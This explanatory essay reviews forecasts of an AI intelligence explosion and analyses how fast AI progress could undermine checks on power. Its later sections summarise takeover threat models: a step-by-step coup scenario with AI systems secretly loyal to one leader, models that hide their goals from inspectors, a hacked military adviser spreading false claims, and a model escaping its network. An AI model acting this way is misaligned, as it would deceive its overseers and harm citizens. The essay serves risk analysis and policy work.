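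The medians also leave out a lot of uncertainty. In August Lifland gave a 10 percent chance that the automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10 percent chance that it would not arrive until after October 2070.

The forecasters changed their forecasts again in November, mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. They calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 percent.

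A result that surprising can mean that either the model or the measurement is wrong. Suppose that METR's evidence is five times as likely if the speed-up is that large as if it isn't. A forecaster who initially gave a speed-up that large a 4 percent chance should then raise the estimate to only 17 percent. If the evidence were 20 times as likely, the estimate should rise to 45 percent. Lifland and colleagues instead concluded that their model needed revision, which is reasonable, but their new dates depend heavily on a report whose best evidence Anthropic redacted.

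One of their new methods keeps only the simulated futures that match the 1.7-fold speed-up. It gives February 2027 for the AI researcher in the table of forecasts. Those futures were rare in the model, so it may describe them badly. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement between these methods is less reassuring than it looks because several of them start from Anthropic's data.

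Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to about 75 percent. Yet by their November calculation, AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. The mismatch is unexplained, but either AI speeds up research at a lower level of ability than they expected, or METR's estimate is too high.

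### Is the feedback loop too weak?

In September 2026, before METR published its assessment, Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, argued that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Naam still expects very fast progress by the standards of other technologies. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, reduces the case to four arguments:

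- OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process.
- Research has diminishing returns, so each gain in AI capability buys a smaller speed-up.
- Faster progress therefore takes exponentially more chips and money.
- AI progress has not yet accelerated.

Later evidence has weakened the last argument most. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures, and METR found one at Anthropic. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whom Smith also cites, make a sceptical case that doesn't depend on that argument. They accept that progress has sped up but find that each unit of it has required more resources than the last, and that ideas are probably getting harder to find.

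Models that predict an intelligence explosion also include diminishing returns, so diminishing returns alone don't rule one out. Cunningham and colleagues observed a 9 percent gain in research effort per capability point. An explosion would need 15 percent, so the feedback loop is 1.7 times too weak. If researchers' labour counts for only a third of research, the loop is five times too weak. The low end of Naam's range is therefore plausible, but it requires labour to matter much less than chips.

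The argument about short tasks is good evidence against full automation today. It is weaker evidence against a speed-up, because a researcher who hands over fifty short jobs a week can get much more done without handing over the whole project.

Naam's follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence* (2026), considers whether running many agents could make up for a weak loop. The available data suggest that running agents in parallel solves problems faster but adds much less ability to solve harder ones. If an agent has a 10 percent chance of solving a problem, ten independent attempts raise that to 65 percent, but if the problem is beyond the model, even a million attempts will not solve it. How far this limits AI research depends on how many useful discoveries are within a good model's reach but need luck or patience, and nobody has measured that.

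Naam's argument is much stronger against self-sustaining acceleration than against a large one-time jump. Even if the feedback loop is five times too weak to sustain acceleration, a company could still make several years of progress in one year when it first automates its research.

### Do people and institutions set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast society changes. For example, if a new drug takes two years to discover and eight to test, and AI makes discovery ten times as fast, patients wait 8.2 years instead of ten. Kapoor and colleagues would ask how to make testing faster instead of treating the delay as permanent.

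Their position builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which classes even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. This does not conflict with Clark's forecast, because an AI system could build its own successor in 2028 while hospitals and courts took another 20 years to reorganise around AI.

This delay should be shortest inside AI companies, which don't need a regulator's permission to change how they do research and whose staff already use the tools. Narayanan still expects people to remain a bottleneck there. He expects AI to take over whatever researchers understand well enough to specify as a task, while people continue to do the essential work in between, which is hard to formalise. This has already happened in software, where many teams have AI write nearly all their code but still need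 engineers. The benefit to the software's users remains unclear.

By Amdahl's law, if the work between tasks takes a tenth of researchers' time, automating the rest can still speed up research by up to ten times. Narayanan's argument therefore rules out an intelligence explosion only if the share of time this human work takes is large or stops shrinking. Narayanan also wants people to keep this role because it lets them oversee the process, so the forecast depends partly on what companies and governments choose.

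Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose answers a computer can check and open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Patel (2026) replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that AI research has many checkable measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Methods that improve such scores tend to be useful elsewhere. For example, engineers designed the transformer for translation, but it also turned out to be good at generating text and images.

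Patel was responding to a critic, Cindy Wu, who thinks that most of the work is defining a measure AI can't game. The evidence from *TasteVal* is mixed. Models beat the human experts but became about half as efficient without a reliable score. Patel's reply is convincing about improving today's kind of model, but less convincing about inventing a new kind.

Others expect the gains to stay narrow. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, thinks AI will become superhuman at the engineering behind large models within a few years, but that this won't make them a dramatically different kind of model. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, also disputes that general superintelligence must follow soon after companies automate AI research. Patel concedes that current AI is worse than people at almost everything, but points out that GPT-6 is better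 than GPT-3 at nearly every task, including many its developers did not target.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Forecasts differ in large part because they are about different events. One person could hold both Clark's 60 percent and Erdil's 20 percent. If AI has a 60 percent chance of being able to build its successor by the end of 2028, and a one in three chance of then surpassing every human expert by the same date, the probability of both is 20 percent. Erdil's own forecasts also differ by event, since "full automation" presumably includes physical work, which needs robots as well as software.

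Forecasts can also differ because they assume different conditions. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Someone who thinks an event has a 50 percent chance under that assumption, but also sees a 30 percent chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, should give 35 percent overall.

Smaller disagreements between forecasts come from different parameter values. In August the *AI 2027* team published a simple formula for predicting when the automated coder will arrive. They take the speed-up that AI gives programmers, subtract one, and assume that the result doubles at a constant rate until the speed-up reaches a required level. Kokotajlo's inputs were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required speed-up of 20. The next table shows the results for other inputs.

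| Inputs | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Required speed-up of 32 | September 2028 |
| Present speed-up of 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Doubling time of 8 months | June 2029 |
| Present speed-up of 1.2 and doubling time of 8 months | January 2031 |

Even the slowest row gives a date less than three years after the first row's. A forecaster using this formula has to expect the trend to break to get a date in the 2040s. Parameters matter more to whether an intelligence explosion happens at all. In Tadepalli's simulations, plausible inputs produced one 49 percent of the time.

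Some disagreement remains even when forecasters are predicting the same event. Erdil and Kokotajlo debated after METR published its assessment, so both could use it, but Erdil still ended up at 20 percent and Kokotajlo at over 50. This gap is smaller than it sounds, because evidence four times as likely if an intelligence explosion is coming as if it isn't would move Erdil from 20 percent to 50. Both agreed that the difference hardly changes how urgently society should prepare.

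People also disagree about what should count as evidence. Kokotajlo and colleagues give some weight to company researchers who say that automated research is close. Lambert (2026) gives such views less weight in *Where I stand on RSI*, arguing that San Francisco's competitive AI culture amplifies any concern. METR's assessment was the largest single influence on Lifland and colleagues, but Mowshowitz thinks it should not have surprised anyone who had listened to the companies. Naam starts from data on real work, while Patel starts from how quickly AI mastered mathematics.

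More discussion doesn't necessarily narrow disagreements between forecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 22 people looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group began with an estimate of 20 percent and the sceptics with 0.12 percent, and neither group changed its estimate much. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that people committed to one view of AI find it hard even to understand another.

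By contrast, experts and superforecasters largely agree about inputs. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the central forecast for the world's large data centres in 2030 was 92 gigawatts among experts and 86 among superforecasters, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups disagree more about what AI will accomplish with all those chips.

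### Turning a forecast into one that can be scored

A forecast can be scored only if people with different views about AI would agree on whether it came true. Clark's forecast is more precise than most, but people would still argue in January 2029 about whether it had come true.

| Clark's wording | What is unclear | A version that can be scored |
|---|---|---|
| "could plausibly" | Whether anyone has to try it | The system actually does it |
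| "autonomously" | How much human help is allowed | Nobody changes its code, data or instructions after the start |
| "its own successor" | How good the new model must be | The new model scores at least three ECI points higher |
| "by the end of 2028" | Who decides, and when | An outside evaluator confirms it by March 2029, or the answer is no |

The revised event is harder to achieve, so Clark might reasonably give it much less than 60 percent. A separate question should cover small models, because Clark expects a demonstration on those first. Under the last row, the forecast would count as wrong even if a company had succeeded but kept it secret.

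Forecasters commonly measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 60 percent scores 0.16 and a forecast of 20 percent scores 0.64. If it doesn't happen, the 60 percent forecast scores 0.36 and the 20 percent forecast scores 0.04. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. For example, someone who believes 60 percent can expect a score of 0.24 by saying so, and 0.33 by exaggerating to 90 percent.

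One outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since events with a 20 percent probability should happen one time in five. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion can't be checked against many outcomes, so people have to score forecasts of smaller steps. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. Forecasting next year's benchmark scores is apparently a different skill from judging what those scores will lead to.

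Some events have no obvious measure. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) is a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. For one such event, it asked people to predict how the panel itself would later judge AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as ordinary probabilities, then corrected this after readers objected (see the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*). The answers were predictions of the share of the panel that would give each judgment, so a forecaster who was certain that 30 of 100 panellists would call progress "rapid" would answer 30 percent, even if that forecaster had no doubt that progress would be rapid.

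### Why forecasts about democracy are harder

None of the forecasts above gives a probability that AI will strengthen rulers more than citizens. Von Knebel's predictions about automation and democracy give the direction of change but no numbers, and Christiano's one-in-three estimate is about what an AI system could do to a government.

A forecaster could easily put a probability on a fall in V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, but it would be hard to attribute the fall to AI, because the index was declining long before current AI systems existed. If a question relied instead on China's recorded protests, a forecaster who predicted successful repression could be scored as correct when censors had merely hidden the protests.

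Conditional forecasts don't solve the problem of identifying causes. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance that a country's index will fall by 0.05 within five years if its police buy face recognition, and a 15 percent chance if they don't. The difference isn't the effect of the technology, because governments planning a crackdown are more likely to buy it.

Conditional forecasts work better when the government doesn't choose the condition. For example, forecasters could predict how arrests of protesters would change if the Delhi High Court banned face recognition at protests. They would also need a question about whether AI helps expose wrongdoing, such as whether Indian newspapers that adopt AI expose more fraudulent contracts than similar papers that don't. Arrests and exposed contracts have no common unit, so forecasters would have to agree in advance how many of one outweigh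 the other.

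## What fast AI progress would do to checks on power

An intelligence explosion could change the odds of authoritarian rule, so a forecast of authoritarian rule should allow for one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30 percent chance of an intelligence explosion in the next 15 years. Entrenched authoritarian rule here means a government that elections, courts and protests can no longer remove. Suppose a country has a 40 percent chance of ending up with it after an explosion and a 15 percent chance without one. The total probability is then

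0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.12 + 0.105 = 0.225

A forecast that ignores the intelligence explosion gives 0.15, which is a third too low. Forecasters who rely on past data can easily make this mistake, because no past year includes such an explosion. The next table changes the first two numbers and keeps the 15 percent.

| Chance of an explosion | Chance of entrenched rule after one | Total |
|---|---|---|
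| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.225 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.165 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.30 |

An intelligence explosion matters to the political forecast only if it changes the chance of entrenched rule from 15 percent, and nobody has measured whether it would. It also might not explain the whole gap between 40 and 15 percent. A tense military rivalry, for example, could lead a government both to rush AI research and to weaken its courts. The case for a large effect comes mainly from scenario analyses.

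### How a short lead could become decisive

GovAI's paper has 22 authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They argue that states, companies and branches of government can check each other only while none can think and act far better than the rest. An intelligence explosion could end that balance, because when progress accelerates, those who trail the leader by a fixed amount of time fall further behind in capability.

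Suppose again that algorithmic efficiency triples in the first year and each later tripling is 20 percent quicker, this time at a leading company. A competitor follows the same path four months behind. The table shows how many times more efficient the leader's algorithms are than the competitor's.

| Years from the start | Steady tripling every year | Each tripling 20 percent quicker |
|---|---|---|
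| 1 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| 4.5 | 1.4 | 12 |

This part of the argument follows by simple arithmetic if we assume the acceleration. It is much less certain that better algorithms would bring military or political power. GovAI gives cyberspace as an example of how they could, since a state with much better AI could find and exploit weaknesses before anyone else. Rivals who saw this coming might threaten or attack first. But GovAI accepts that even superhuman AI might not speed up other technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulatory approval take time.

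Institutions may also be too slow to keep up with fast AI progress. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, forcing society to make one hard-to-reverse decision after another. If that century of progress took ten years, a four-year presidential term would contain 40 years of it. They also argue that making AI reliably do what its developers intend would not be enough, because whoever controls such an AI could use it to take over.

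Courts can sometimes block a government's action within days, but only if someone knows about it and brings a case. AI companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. During an intelligence explosion, a legislature could be debating a model several generations out of date.

The last part of the argument is that a few people could command work that once needed thousands. GovAI estimates that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) a day. On research tasks lasting up to eight hours, models produced about 500,000 tokens on average. Dividing the two gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if a day of research takes ten times more or fewer tokens. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's models.

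An executive with an AI workforce would have fewer employees who could object or talk to a journalist. The models in which AI replaces people's cooperation and people lose bargaining power describe the same change in governments and economies, but an intelligence explosion could cause it before voters had time to respond.

### One route to a coup, step by step

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a state. It identifies three dangers: AI systems that openly obey one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful AI. One of its fictional stories, which begins in 2030, combines all three.

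| What happens | What supports it | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The US government merges frontier AI development into one project under Reeves | A congressional commission has called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI | The government agrees and gives one person very broad authority |
| The project builds AI that can improve itself and pulls far ahead | Davidson puts a 40 percent chance on three years of progress in the first four months after full automation | AI can do all the research, and no rival is close |
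| Reeves replaces the researchers with AI that answers only to him | Automation speeds up research, and project leaders have wide freedom to organise it | Nobody with authority over Reeves insists on human staff |
| Reeves has this AI make every later system secretly loyal to him | Researchers have built models that hide their goals | Hiding a loyalty becomes easier than finding one |
| The military puts the systems into drones, tanks and communications | Armies fear falling behind their rivals | The military depends on one supplier, and its tests miss the loyalty |
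| Combat robots surround the White House, and Reeves declares himself head of state | A few dozen soldiers have been enough for some past coups | Other forces and the public can't or won't resist |

The steps driven by competition have the best support, since companies and armies have strong reasons to automate. The secret loyalty is more speculative. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that such deception is still basic and easy to discover, and that building it into a model takes a lot of technical work. They expect that AI will do that work in future, and that outside inspectors will have to rely on weaker AI.

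The evidence for the last step is also weaker than it looks. Sixty soldiers removed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. These cases show that a small force can be enough if no one else resists. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

Davidson and colleagues don't say how likely the story is or how many leaders would want to seize power. If each of the six steps had an 80 percent chance of following from the ones before, the whole story would have a 26 percent chance, and at 50 percent per step, less than 2 percent. The total risk of a coup is higher than the risk of any one story, because a coup could also happen in other ways, such as a company secretly building an army of drones or a president hacking the military's robots.

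The most plausible route is another of their scenarios, in which a head of state takes control of the best AI and uses it to win elections, watch the population and prosecute opponents selectively, then invokes emergency powers and finally dissolves the legislature. This requires no robots or secret loyalties. Elected leaders have already removed checks on their power without AI, in countries such as Hungary and Venezuela. An elected leader also starts with legal authority over the police and army, which Reeves has to obtain by deception.

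The scenario analyses broadly agree, but they are not independent. Davidson is also an author of the GovAI paper, which cites *AI-Enabled Coups* for part of its argument about power. Hadshar is a researcher at Forethought, which published both *AI-Enabled Coups* and the paper by MacAskill and Moorhouse. In an interview, 80,000 Hours discusses another of Hadshar's scenarios, in which the executives of a single AI company come to dominate the United States and eventually the world.

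### What could still stop a takeover

Fast AI progress would most undermine the expectation that rivals will catch up. At today's pace, that expectation is well supported. Davidson and colleagues expect the number of leading AI projects to shrink, but they also report evidence against this. In one dataset, four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty have done so since. Better algorithms also make older achievements cheaper to copy every year.

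GovAI cites a May 2026 estimate that open models, which anyone can download and run, were four months behind the best closed ones. If the leading developer fit three years of progress at today's pace into four months, the same delay would leave open models roughly as far behind as GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, was behind ChatGPT.

That gap grows if AI progress keeps accelerating. If progress instead jumps once and then slows, as in the models where returns to research are below 1, the follower makes the same jump four months later and most of the leader's advantage disappears. The leader would then have only a few months to make its advantage last, perhaps by buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging their research.

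Access to an open model also doesn't provide the chips needed to run it. GovAI estimates that an organisation with a ten-thousandth of OpenAI's computing power could run the equivalent of 2,000 expert researchers. That is far more than any human rights group employs, but OpenAI could run 10,000 times as many. Open models would therefore help civil society most with tasks that need a fixed amount of work, such as checking every government contract. They would help less in a direct contest, such as defending a network against an attacker with far more computing power.

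Physical limits would weaken less, because a software intelligence explosion would not immediately create any factories, soldiers or police. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, but they say robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task. For at least the first months, these limits would be a serious obstacle for a company executive who has no army, but less of one for a president who already commands an army and only needs it to keep obeying.

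Rulers also need people to accept their authority. Most of the effect in the persuasion trials faded within months, so they give little reason to think that AI could permanently win over a hostile population. But a coup may need people not to resist for only a few days. In another scenario by Davidson and colleagues, officers hack an AI system that advises the military and use it to tell everyone that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded.

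Defenders can use AI too, and GovAI thinks they might keep pace with attackers in cybersecurity. Elsewhere, defence often depends more on physical work. A virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. Similarly, AI could draft a legal challenge as quickly as an unlawful decree, but a judge would still have to hear the case and the police would have to obey the ruling.

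Defenders also need good enough AI. Companies have sound safety reasons to keep their strongest hacking and weapons-related capabilities from the public, but executives and senior officials may still have access. Defensive AI is therefore a check on power only if courts, legislatures and journalists have it before a crisis, because it would be of little use if they had to request it from the people they were investigating.

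### How voters can slow AI progress

Politics also affects whether an intelligence explosion happens. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI might be able to do all AI research while people still do some of it, because of regulation or slow adoption. This claim is narrower than the argument that institutions set the pace of AI's effects on society, because it is about institutions slowing AI research itself. Voters can also limit the supply of computing power.

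On 3 November 2026, US voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, residents removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after campaigning for a moratorium on new data centres until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. In September, Abbott had already told the state's environmental regulator to halt permits. Goldman Sachs estimates that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45 percent of planned US capacity.

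Local opponents were already blocking or delaying data center projects before the vote. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 such projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of the year, which roughly matched the total for all of 2025. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports 45 more, worth $68 billion, in the second quarter. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) gives an estimate of $64 billion in halted investment for the third quarter.

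The first two figures combine delays with cancellations, and a company can build a rejected project somewhere else, so the totals must overstate the lost computing power. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility costs and pollution. Few of these voters needed a view on intelligence explosions to oppose the projects.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a country's stock of AI chips would have tripled in a year, from 100 to 300 units, but such restrictions prevent 45 percent of the increase. The stock reaches 210 instead, a level it would have reached after about eight months without restrictions, so the country is about four months behind schedule. The delay would grow if the restrictions continued, and shrink if companies built in other states or abroad.

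Building fewer data centres would directly weaken the loop in which revenue pays for more chips. The effect on a software intelligence explosion depends on whether AI researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments. If they can't, the November 2026 votes may slow AI research considerably. If they can, companies that already have large data centres could keep accelerating while newcomers struggled to find sites.

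Restrictions could therefore make an explosion less likely but more dangerous if it happened. If they cut the chance of an explosion in the opening example from 0.3 to 0.2, the total probability of entrenched authoritarian rule falls from 0.225 to 0.20. But if they also leave fewer companies at the frontier, and this raises the chance of entrenched rule after an explosion from 0.4 to 0.5, the total falls only to 0.22. It could rise if construction moved to countries whose residents can't vote against it.

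Voters can use this power only while elections work. A ruler who no longer had to face elections could approve data centres over local objections, especially if they believed a rival state was about to pull ahead. Democratic backsliding could therefore speed up AI progress, which might then make the backsliding harder to reverse.

### Safeguards that could concentrate power

GovAI wants governments to learn much more about what happens inside AI companies. Companies would report how much of their research is done by AI and how fast their models are improving. Independent auditors might also work inside the companies, as US nuclear inspectors do at power plants. To control the pace of AI progress, GovAI suggests safety requirements, a limit on how fast capabilities grow, the option to shut down dangerous experiments, and verifiable international agreements. It also proposes emergency plans,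 AI that follows the law, and AI tools that help citizens and branches of government detect and challenge unlawful uses of AI.

GovAI warns that a government could use a poorly designed system for stopping research to slow down every company except a favoured one. Suppose a regulator limits companies to doubling their algorithmic efficiency in a year but exempts one for defence work, and that company improves ninefold. If they all started level, the exempt company ends the year 4.5 times as efficient as the others. That is a bigger advantage than a four-month lead gave after four years of acceleration in the earlier example.

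Security measures can have a similar effect. GovAI suggests running some automated research on networks cut off from the internet, which would make it harder for a model to escape or for a spy to steal it. But fewer people would then see what the project was doing. If auditors reported only to the president, the legislature would lack information that the president had.

Davidson and colleagues propose rules that also bind the people at the top. Armies would buy AI from several suppliers, no single person could command enough military AI to stage a coup, and security systems would apply to senior executives too. They advise against merging AI development into a single government project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power, but not all of them without help.

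Sending the legislature the same reports as the president would be an easy first step. Giving several organisations access to the strongest models would do more to prevent a monopoly, but it would also create more places from which the models could be stolen.
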